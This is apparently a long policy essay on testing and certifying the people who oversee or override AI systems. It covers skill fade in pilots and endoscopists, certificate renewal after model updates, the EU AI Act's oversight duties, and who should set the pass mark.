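A professional licence is much weaker evidence that clinicians can tell when the software is wrong. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979* (2026) quotes the bill's author on a 2023 experiment in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73 to 62 per cent when they used a systematically biased AI model. In the experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants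 descriptions of patients with breathing trouble. One of the biased models diagnosed pneumonia in anybody aged 80 or over. Showing the clinicians which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly help them resist its mistakes.

The participants were qualified for this work and did it reasonably well alone, so they did not lack medical knowledge. They answered an online survey and could not examine a real patient, which may have made them more willing to accept the model's answer. But the mammography experiments found the same tendency among radiologists. Endoscopists who worked with AI also lost skill, which suggests that an old licence may overstate what its holder can do now.

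A medical licence is reasonable evidence of the skill tier 2 adds, which is choosing a better decision. It largely leaves out the tier 1 skill of telling right AI outputs from wrong ones. The airline pilot's test has a similar gap.

### Privileges for using AI

Several organisations have proposed more specific preparation. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards advised that doctors who use AI remain responsible for the outcome and should be ready to explain why they followed or rejected its advice. In 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, called for staff to be trained on the AI tools they use. Radiologists can take a certificate course in imaging AI from their professional society. These measures teach people about AI or hold them responsible for using it, but they do not establish anyone's hit rate or false override rate on a particular system.

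A hospital could measure those rates through its existing system of privileges. Suppose it buys software that marks suspected tumours on scans. Radiologists who want to use it would first need the ordinary privilege to read those scans. They would then be tested on past scans with known outcomes, including tumours the software missed, healthy tissue it wrongly marked and many scans it read correctly. A colleague would review their first cases with real patients, as happens with surgeons new to the robot. The hospital would not need to judge anyone by overrides made at the bedside, which should make the test easier to reconcile with laws like the Right to Override Act.

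A radiologist who fails the test should read scans without the software, or with a colleague who has passed, just as a surgeon without robotic privileges can still perform open surgery. Requiring the radiologist to accept whatever the software recommends would in effect let the software make the diagnosis, which AB 1979 seeks to prevent. It would also leave patients exposed to the software's mistakes, which this radiologist is bad at noticing. For decision support, the skill condition is therefore better applied to using the tool than to disagreeing with it. This works only while reading scans without the software is safe enough. If the software becomes much more accurate than most radiologists, having weaker radiologists read without it would harm patients, and the hospital would do better to give those scans to someone else.

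A skill condition on the override itself makes more sense for blocks like the one in Strom's trial, where the software prevents the clinician from acting. Suppose such a block stops 100 orders a year, 10 of them for patients who need both drugs. If every prescriber must call the pharmacy first, all 10 patients risk a delay. If HIV specialists place 8 of those 10 orders, the hospital could grant specialists who pass a test the privilege of going ahead at once, with a pharmacist reviewing each order the same day. Only 2 patients would then risk a delay.

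Reviewing afterwards is reasonable here because the danger from this combination usually builds over several days, so the pharmacist has time to catch a mistake. It would be reckless to wait with an injection that could kill within minutes, so the second person has to agree first. In an emergency with nobody available, the prescriber would still need to be able to proceed alone, and the hospital could examine the decision later, much as regulators do after a captain breaks a flight rule.

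Nurses need a different arrangement because many of the alerts they doubt call for treatment they cannot replace on their own authority. In Hart's case, a physician who could replace it happened to be within earshot. A hospital could let any nurse withhold a treatment that seems dangerous and require a physician to respond within a set number of minutes. The limit should depend on the illness, since delaying antibiotics for real sepsis can also kill. Hospitals could record how long nurses waited as well as how often they were right. If physicians are regularly too far away to respond in time, the hospital needs to fix its staffing before it questions the nurses' competence.

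## Keeping a certificate valid as skills fade and systems change

An override certificate needs rules for both fading skills and changes to the AI system. A radiologist who passes a hospital's override test in January has shown skill with the software in use at the time. By December, the radiologist may have read thousands of scans with the software's help and hardly any without it, and the supplier may have replaced the software twice.

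### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why automation erodes the skill operators need in an emergency. Suppose engineers automate a chemical plant and keep an operator to take over when the controls fail. Because he no longer runs the plant by hand, he loses the fine timing the job requires. When he takes over, the plant swings around its target instead of settling, and he can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault or his own clumsiness. He also needs more skill than usual, because a takeover usually comes when something is already wrong.

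An operator's knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Even an expert needs time to catch up with what the plant is doing. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how things were running.

The first people to supervise an automated plant rely on experience from running it manually, which their successors will lack. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" adds that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice. It recommends a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that is impossible, practice on a simulator. No simulator can rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators also need general methods for diagnosing problems.

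### Which skills pilots lose

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested which skills suffer. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator for about five hours. A second pilot carried out their orders but gave no advice.

The pilots first followed a programmed route with three levels of help. They flew on autopilot, then by hand with a display that shows how to move the controls, and then by hand from the basic instruments alone. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying from the basic instruments alone, but most did it well. During the arrival they strayed off course on one of 48 occasions, and Casner and colleagues found no reliable difference between the three levels. Pilots had more trouble in the busy minutes after an abandoned landing, when they missed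 12 of 32 speed targets at one of the two hand-flown levels and 2 of 32 at the other.

Casner and colleagues then took away the computer that tracks the aircraft's position, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacon. All had trained in this but no longer practised it. Nearly all could tune a beacon and fly to it, but 7 of the 16 misjudged where to abandon the landing, 6 did not fly the published heading afterwards and 3 descended below the minimum height. Only one pilot made none of these mistakes.

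Finally, the researchers made instruments fail, having secretly disabled the system that warns of such failures.

| Failure | Noticed a problem | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their assigned height |
| Heading indicator skewed | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

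Half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times during the airspeed failure, which resembled the one that led to the crash of Air France flight 447.

The pilots' minds wandered from the flight about 20 per cent of the time when the computer navigated and 5 per cent when they navigated themselves. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow what the computer is doing, but the inattentive pilots may have been weaker to begin with. The study had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group, so it cannot show how much skill anyone had lost.

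It corrects Bainbridge on one point. Thoroughly learned hand control seems to last better than the ability to keep track of a situation and work out what has gone wrong. Under the proposed tiers, the handling skill that tier 3 adds may outlast the tier 1 skill of judging the machine's outputs.

A renewal test should therefore check handling only briefly, unlike the first type-rating test, which is mostly about handling. That would leave time to test navigation without the computer and responses to faults that trigger no alarm. Examiners should score what pilots do after they notice a problem, since nearly all the pilots tested did notice. They should also change the faults each time. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better than the others, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

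### The colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence from medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI software to mark possible growths, then had it on for some days and off for others. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI.

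The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards the figure was 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex.

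Other things changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that examinations at the centres rose from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors could explain the result. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months. The extra patients came mainly from waiting lists, after Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, and may have differed in ways the records do not show. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, a pattern chance alone would tend to produce.

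Another figure from the study makes lost skill a less convincing explanation. On days when the software was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is also lower than before it arrived. That difference could be chance, but detection would be expected to fall both with and without the software if patients had fewer adenomas or doctors had less time. Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect that trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse.

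A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
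|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a small lasting loss, but not with one as large as the Polish study suggests. The inexperienced doctors' results are harder to judge because their last period began well over a year after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss, and because some of them did fewer than 30 examinations in that last period.

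The two results are compatible if doctors who use AI every day get into the habit of waiting for its marks, and lose the habit once the AI is permanently removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest something like this, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes around the screen less when AI was on. Even a temporary habit would matter to a certification scheme, because when software that staff use every day suddenly fails, they are in the same position as the Polish doctors, with no time to readjust.

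There is too little evidence to say how soon a doctor's certificate should expire. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one, whose authors have since described it as a source of hypotheses, not firm conclusions.

### Programmers and other knowledge workers

The experiments on knowledge workers are better controlled, but most measure skill learning rather than skill loss. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior software engineers complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with access to an AI assistant. According to Anthropic, the AI company that published the results, the group with AI averaged 50 per cent on a quiz straight afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the group without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding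 faults in code, the skill that someone checking an AI's code needs most. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how the engineers used the assistant. Four who left all the work to it averaged 39 per cent, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent. These groups are tiny. The engineers also chose how to use the assistant, so the keener learners may have been the ones who asked better questions.

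Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people did worse on their own after using AI for a session of about 15 minutes. In their second experiment, people solved fraction problems with or without AI, and then everyone did three more without it. Those who had used AI got 71 per cent right, and the others got 77 per cent. Among the AI users, those who said they had mostly asked for answers scored 65 per cent, and those who said they had asked for hints scored 76 per cent. People are unlikely to have forgotten fractions in 15 minutes, and pay did not depend on correct answers, so part of the gap probably reflects lower effort. Lower effort is also a problem in an overseer, but a refresher course may not fix it.

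Certifiers cannot tell from practice records who has kept learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website that does not enforce limits on AI use. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of elite contests. Two programmers can submit equally good work with AI but differ greatly in what they can do alone, so a renewal test needs a part that bans AI.

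Some skill loss from using AI seems avoidable. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who received feedback on how they were using an AI assistant later scored about as well without the assistant as people who had never had one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) found only industry data and self-reports on experienced programmers who have handed most of their coding to AI, and such evidence cannot establish that AI caused a loss of skill.

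### Ways to renew a certificate

Pilots and reactor operators already renew their permissions in several ways, and hospitals are starting to consider another.

| Method | Interval | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum recent practice | Pilots: three take-offs and landings every 90 days, and six instrument approaches every 6 months. Reactor operators: 56 to 60 hours on shift every quarter | Small if normal work supplies the practice |
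| Simulator check | Captains of jets: every 12 months, and every 24 months on each type they command | An examiner, time off work and a simulator that can cost over $10 million |
| Requalification programme | Reactor operators: a programme of up to 24 months with a written examination, plus an operating test every year | At many plants, roughly one working week in six |
| Work without automation | No standard interval | Any benefit the automation would have brought |
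| Withdrawal after a poor result | After a failed check | Retraining, and someone to cover the shifts |

Recent practice is the easiest condition to enforce, because an employer only has to check a log. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Recent flight experience* requires pilots to handle the controls themselves for the three take-offs and landings, in the same type of aircraft if it needs a type rating. It does not include this requirement for the six instrument approaches, which are closer to the mental skills that Casner and colleagues found weak. An employer also cannot tell from a log whether the practice was any good.

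The same rules deal sensibly with lapses. A captain who has missed the 90-day deadline can fly the missing take-offs and landings in daylight without passengers. A pilot whose instrument practice has lapsed can catch up alone for another six months, and after that must pass a check. A hospital could likewise let a radiologist who has been away for four months practise on old scans, and require a new test after a year's absence.

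Airline pilots follow separate but similar rules. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, objects that the rules do not require regular hand-flying between yearly checks, although American and European regulators encourage it. The yearly check may include only a few minutes of hand-flying.

Requalification is the most thorough method and the most expensive. Under the eCFR, renewing a reactor operator's licence depends on the programme and its tests, satisfactory past performance, and a continuing need for the person at the plant. The last condition stops people from keeping a licence for a job they no longer do. This much training makes sense for a few thousand people whose mistakes could cause a disaster, but it is hard to justify for every office worker who approves an AI system's invoices.

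Working without the automation gives people practice on real cases. In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduling periods with the AI off and recording doctors' performance with and without it separately. They argue that doctors who rely on a tool may use their attention better elsewhere, and that this reliance is harmless as long as the hospital protects the skills it will need when the tool fails or misleads.

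In the Norwegian results, inexperienced doctors found a polyp in about 8 fewer patients per 100 without the software. This suggests that switching it off one day in five would lead them to miss polyps in one or two more patients per 100 overall. Experienced doctors showed no measurable difference. But the Polish doctors were already working without AI in nearly half their examinations when their results fell. If the fall was real, alternating days did not prevent it. Longer periods without AI might work better, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

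Withdrawal is the hardest method to apply fairly, because luck has a large effect on the result of a single test. Suppose a renewal test includes 20 wrong outputs and an overseer must catch at least 10. Ana, who catches 60 per cent on average, will fail about 13 per cent of the time, and Ben, who catches 40 per cent, will fail about 76 per cent of the time. One test therefore separates them fairly well. But if Ana takes the test every six months for two years, she has a 42 per cent chance of failing at least once, even though her skills have not declined.

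A failed test should therefore lead to immediate suspension of the riskier powers, retraining and a second test, not dismissal. The NRC can similarly require reactor operators who fail a test to complete more training before they return to their duties. Meanwhile, the overseer can keep the power to make stops that do little harm, and can still propose substitutions for a certified colleague to approve.

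### When an update should void a certificate

A person's certificate can become outdated when the system changes, even if they practise every day. Aviation addresses this with *differences training*, which prepares pilots who know one version of an aircraft to fly another. The FAA grades the differences from A to E. At level A, pilots only need to read about them. At level B, they take a lesson, often on a computer, and at higher levels they train on increasingly realistic simulators. If the differences are large enough, pilots need a new type rating.

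The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much safety can depend on the grade. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX cheaply, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. The FAA chose level B, which did not require it. But the MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor, and the pilots' manual did not explain it. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The FAA made simulator training compulsory before the MAX returned to service.

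MCAS was a small part of the aircraft, so the size of a change is a poor guide to how much retraining it requires. A better guide is whether the change could surprise someone competent on the old version and whether that person would still respond correctly.

This is harder to answer for AI models. Aircraft engineers can list what they have changed, and a variant may then fly for decades. A company may replace an AI model every few months, and retraining can change its behaviour on tasks that nobody meant to affect. Even an honest list of changes is then not enough to design differences training from, so someone has to test the new model to find where it goes wrong.

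A system update can void part of a certificate and leave the rest valid. A radiologist still understands tumours after a change of software, just as a pilot keeps their licence after a change of aircraft. But the tier 1 finding that the radiologist can tell this system's right outputs from its wrong ones may no longer hold. That finding should lapse if the new version makes different kinds of mistake, or if its error rate has fallen so far that the old pass mark is too low. An update that moves the controls or changes a safety limit also calls for a new test of the takeover or bypass skills it affects, but one that only changes the screen colours needs just a notice.

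Before the new version goes into use, an employer could find out which case applies by testing a sample of certified overseers, perhaps 20, on its right and wrong outputs. If they still meet the standard, their colleagues need only a briefing on what has changed. Otherwise, everyone should take the test.

Collecting a model's genuine errors for each retest would take a lot of work. If a model is wrong 1 per cent of the time, someone must check about 5,000 outputs to find 50 errors. If the next version is wrong half as often, they must check about 10,000. Planted errors take less work to produce but may not resemble the model's own. As with Bainbridge's operators, the better the system, the more work it takes to keep its overseers ready, and with a new model every three months, the employer would have to repeat that work four times a year.

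Certificates should stay partly in force on the day of an update, because unfamiliar errors are most likely then and cancelling every certificate would leave nobody with the power to correct them. Overseers should still be able to stop the system and reject its outputs, but should need a second person's agreement for substitutions until the test results arrive. The employer can also try the new version on a small share of the work while the old one handles the rest. An urgent security fix may have to go in at once, but most updates can wait a few weeks. If models change too often for the employer to finish testing one before the next arrives, it should skip some versions or stop relying on its overseers to catch the system's errors.

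## Choosing who sets and checks the standard

An employer that retests its overseers after an update has to decide what score is good enough, and a low pass mark costs it less than a high one. Lawmakers could set the pass mark instead, but so far they have mostly required overseers to be competent and left employers to define competence.

### Competent oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts many of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or judges creditworthiness. Article 14 covers how developers must design these systems for human oversight. Under Article 14(4), set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

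- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The list does not distinguish between rejecting an output and replacing it with a better one, although replacement takes more skill. It also sets requirements for the product rather than the overseer, so a developer can comply by supplying a clear screen, accurate instructions and a working stop button, even if the overseer never reads the instructions.

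Article 26(2) of the Act requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support those people (as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*). The Act does not define how much competence is necessary. It contains no test, tiers or certificate, so a deployer that has sent someone on a half-day course can argue that it has complied.

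Article 14(5) adds a safeguard for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose both checkers have Ana's rates, a hit rate of 60 per cent and a false override rate of 2 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. Since either can block a match, together they block 84 per cent of the wrong matches and about 4 per cent of the right ones. Two people with Ben's rates would block 64 per cent of the wrong matches and 19 per cent of the right ones, so a second checker does not make up for low skill. The Act also lets EU or national law waive the second check if it would be disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can lead to someone being detained.

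None of these duties applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit software. For AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives a date of 2 August 2028. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendments also weakened a broader duty to train staff, so that organisations must take measures to support staff "AI literacy" but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

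McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has said who the overseer is or how to enforce the duty. The complaint about enforcement is too strong, because the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for deployers that break Article 26. But inspectors have no pass mark to judge an overseer by. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that regulators can see only procedure, such as whether a company assigned and trained somebody, and not whether that person could correct the system. That is true if an inspector only reads files, but one who gave the overseer 100 past outputs, some of them wrong, could observe a good deal of the skill directly.

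The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests that institutions keep a list of the competences each role needs, regularly test how operators decide without the system, and plant anomalies to measure how accurately and quickly operators respond. It also recommends outside audits of both the operators and the software. The checklist is voluntary and sets no scores, but an institution that followed it would collect most of the data needed for a certificate.

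### Rules in Canada and the United States

Canada's federal government ties its requirements to the harm a decision could do. Departments fill in a questionnaire, and the score puts the system on one of four levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the questionnaire as having 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The table compares the training requirements in the 2023 version of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* with those in its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a proposal that preceded the directive's June 2025 amendment.

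| Level | Typical effects of a decision | Training, 2023 version | Training, 2024 proposal | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | None | How to use and explain the system, by role | The system may decide alone |
| II | Likely reversible, short-term | Documentation | As level I | The system may decide alone |
| III | Hard to reverse, ongoing | Documentation and courses | Adds technical aspects, and must recur | A person makes the final decision |
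| IV | Irreversible, perpetual | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify that staff completed them | As level III | A person makes the final decision |

These levels rank decisions by how hard they are to undo, which is also a sound basis for ranking override powers. They do not rank the people who make the decisions. Even at level IV, the 2023 version required departments to verify only that staff had finished the training, and the 2024 proposal left out that check. An officer could therefore learn nothing from the course and still make irreversible decisions.

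A 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget requires US federal agencies to periodically train and assess the operators of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The training and assessment must be specific to the system the operators use, so that they can interpret its output and act on it. An agency that does not meet this requirement or any of the memorandum's other minimum practices must stop using the AI for that purpose unless it has a waiver. The memorandum lets each agency choose the assessment and the passing standard, so one agency could use a simulator and another a ten-question quiz.

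California's privacy rules instead use human competence to help determine which automated decisions they cover. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026 (California Office of Administrative Law, *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*, 2025). They regulate technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a business can fall outside this part of the rules by keeping a person involved. According to the conditions quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), that person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

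This is a good short definition of an overseer, but it gives businesses a reason to overstate their reviewers' skill. Suppose a lender's reviewers approve the software's decisions on 400 loan applications a day. If the lender can claim that they know how to interpret the output and that they analyse each case, it avoids the duties that apply to automated decisions. Certification by an outside body would make it much harder for the lender to make that claim falsely.

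The clearest official suggestion of certification comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose framework for managing AI risk is voluntary. The NIST guidance reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MAP-3.4* advises organisations to "define and develop certification procedures for operating AI systems within defined contexts of use". The phrase "defined contexts of use" would tie a certificate to a task and setting. The guidance does not specify who should issue certificates.

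### Four possible certifiers

The organisation that deploys the system could certify its own staff, as hospitals do when they grant privileges. The system's maker could certify them instead, and German rules already rely on manufacturers to train the people who supervise driverless vehicles. A professional body or the state could also be the certifier.

| Certifier | Knowledge | Independence | Cost |
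|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying organisation | Knows the work, the staff and the harm each mistake does, but sees only its own share of the system's errors | Weak, since it needs enough certified people to fill its shifts | High per person if each employer builds its own test |
| System's maker | Sees errors from many customers, but knows little about each workplace | Weak, since demanding training makes the product harder to sell | Low per person, because one test can serve every customer |
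| Professional body | Knows what a good decision looks like, but often less about the software | Fairly strong towards makers, weaker where members gain from keeping others out | Moderate, and usually paid by the candidates |
| State | Has little first-hand knowledge, but can demand records from the others | Fairly strong, except when it is also the deployer | High, and its rules change slowly |

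Sharing a test among employers can greatly reduce the cost per overseer. Suppose a good test for one product costs €200,000, mostly to pay experts to find and confirm genuine errors. An employer with 10 overseers would spend €20,000 on each. If 400 employers of that size shared the test, it would cost €50 per overseer. But a shared test may not suit every workplace. For example, cases from a city hospital may be a poor test for someone who reads scans in a rural clinic.

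Members of professional bodies have their own interests in the standard, so these bodies are a less neutral compromise than they can seem. In North Carolina, a state board made up mostly of practising dentists ordered non-dentists to stop selling teeth whitening, which they offered at lower prices than dentists did. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from competition law, because the state did not actively supervise it. A board of radiologists that set the test for overriding diagnostic software might likewise allow only radiologists to take it.

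The state is least independent when it is also the buyer of the system. In Canada, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat writes the directive and other departments run most of the systems. This at least separates those who write the rule from the office that has to clear a backlog of applications. The American memorandum requires someone who did not help develop the system to review its impact assessment, but that reviewer works for the same agency.

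### What Boeing gained from a short course

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of letting makers influence a training standard, even when they don't formally set it. The FAA set the standard for the MAX, but it relied for its facts on Boeing, which stood to gain if pilots could skip the simulator.

In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that one of its technical pilots had discovered in November 2016 that MCAS, the new flight-control software, could act at much lower speeds than the FAA had been led to believe. Boeing did not correct the FAA. The FAA group responsible for pilot training still thought that MCAS worked only in a rare high-speed manoeuvre, so it agreed to leave the software out of its report on what pilots needed to learn. A jury acquitted the pilot of fraud in 2022, but the verdict did not undo Boeing's admissions.

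An airline could have required more training than the FAA did. In 2017 the Indonesian airline Lion Air considered simulator training for its MAX pilots. Boeing was the company best placed to know why pilots might need that training, but messages it later released show its staff trying to talk Lion Air out of it. The first MAX to crash belonged to Lion Air. Simulator sessions might not have prevented the crash, since the simulators of the time did not reproduce a fault in MCAS.

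Brazil's regulator compared the old and new aircraft itself and listed MCAS among the differences pilots had to learn about. A second certifier can catch what the first one missed if it does its own work, but it adds very little if it only signs off on the maker's description. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about such systems to the FAA.

Companies that sell AI have a similar incentive. A hospital choosing between two equally accurate products will probably prefer the one whose maker says staff can learn to oversee it from an hour-long video.

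### Dividing the work

No single certifier has both the knowledge and the independence, so it is best to split the job. The maker should hand over its records of the system's errors and of every change, but have no say in the pass mark. The employer can then run the test in its own workplace, using the kinds of cases its staff handle. Where the right answer depends on professional judgement, members of the profession should supply it. An outside authority should approve the pass mark and keep some of the cases secret. The NRC's new reactor rules already divide the work similarly, with the plant running examinations under a programme the regulator has approved.

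The outside authority can retest a random sample of overseers instead of testing everybody. Suppose an employer has certified 100 overseers and 30 of them are below standard. If the authority retests 10 chosen at random, the sample will include three of the weak ones on average, and will include none only about 2 per cent of the time. One failed retest could be bad luck, but several would justify suspending the employer's right to certify. An internal test would be enough for an employer that uses AI to sort office post.

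The standard should specify the rates that overseers must reach and leave open how they learn to do so. Johannes Walter, an economics researcher, told Andrews in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that there is not much literature on how to improve judges' decisions when they receive AI advice. A regulator that required a 20-hour course today would be guessing at what to teach. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for criteria on overseers' moral character as well as their competence and knowledge. Character is much harder to test fairly, and a narrower check, such as one for past fraud in a similar job, would be easier to defend.

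*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, whose author runs a compliance firm, considers whether a contract could replace a certificate. A company that sells AI-assisted work with human backup would promise to pay its clients if the backup failed. A company with incompetent staff could not afford to make this promise. The payment would have to be large enough to cover failures that clients cannot prove. If each failure costs a client €100,000 and the client can prove only half of them, the company must promise €200,000 per proven failure for the client to break even.

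Courts may refuse to enforce a promise to pay twice the loss. On the paper's reading, American law limits such payments to roughly what would compensate for the loss. English law allows more when the clause protects a legitimate interest, but according to the paper, no known court decision recognises human backup as such an interest. Bad decisions also often harm people who are not the clients. A rejected job applicant has no contract with the software supplier, so contracts could supplement a certificate but not replace it.

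### The risk of too few overseers

Requiring a licence tends to reduce the number of people who do a job. The economists Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared areas on either side of American state borders, where one state licensed an occupation and its neighbour did not, and estimated that licensing cut the number of workers by 17 to 27 per cent on average. The benefits are less certain. A 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only 2 of 12 studies. But one study of the early twentieth century found that maternal deaths fell by roughly 7 per cent where American states began to license midwives.

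An override certificate should be less of a burden than an occupational licence, because people without one can still do the rest of their job, and earning one need not take years of schooling. But requiring one could still leave shifts uncovered. Keeping one certified person on duty at all hours takes at least five certified people working ordinary weeks, allowing for holidays. If only four members of an eight-person team pass, some nights will have nobody who can replace the AI's decision with their own.

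Whether the gap matters depends on who would otherwise have been on duty. If it would have been someone like Ben, whose overrides usually do more harm than good, it is better to have nobody making substitutions, as long as somebody can still stop the system. If it would have been someone as good as Ana, the gap does harm, and the employer should find a way to cover it, such as having a certified colleague at another site approve proposals by telephone.

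Real shortages will still occur, especially when a scheme is new. The American memorandum is a reasonable model for handling them. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, but must recertify the waiver every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary. An employer short of overseers could have a similar waiver with a firm end date. If it keeps renewing the waiver, either it is not training enough people or the pass mark is wrong. The certifier should therefore publish how many people pass and how the failures are distributed. A test with small print and a short time limit, for example, may exclude people who would oversee the system well.

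### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the "liability sponge", the person who takes the blame without much control, a "moral crumple zone". Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it.

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The NTSB blamed the test driver's inattention, but also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately and supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

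A certificate could make it easier for a company to blame its overseer after an accident. The company could point out that the overseer had passed a test on exactly this kind of error and missed it anyway. Workers who expect this may refuse to take the test, or may override the AI far too often once they have passed.

The certificate can also protect the overseer if it records the rates as well as the pass. In 1,000 cases with 50 wrong outputs, someone with Ana's hit rate of 60 per cent will miss 20 on average while working to the certified standard. One missed error is therefore no evidence of negligence. An employer that accepted a 60 per cent hit rate accepted those misses in advance and should be held responsible for them. The overseer is personally at fault only if they were not looking at all, or if they did much worse than their test result over many cases.

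This defence works only if the certificate also states the test conditions. An overseer who caught 60 per cent of errors at 30 cases an hour may catch far fewer at 90. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* recounts a case in which advisers had formal authority to override a system's classifications, but heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often kept them from using it. If an employer exceeds the tested workload, the certificate should stop counting as evidence against the overseer.

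The EDPS checklist recommends limiting the workload on every shift and, after a failure, analysing root causes instead of looking for someone to blame. It also treats a system that needs frequent correction as defective and advises against using it until its developers have fixed it. A company should not be able to sell or run such a system just because it has certified someone to catch the system's mistakes.

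### Contesting a decision and overriding a system

Most people affected by an automated decision will never hold a certificate to override it. A woman whose benefits stop after a software error, for example, has no access to the controls. She needs a right to *contest* the decision, which obliges someone else to review it. A competence test makes sense for overriding, which changes what the system does, but not for contesting, which changes nothing until a reviewer agrees. If her complaint is mistaken, it takes some of a reviewer's time.

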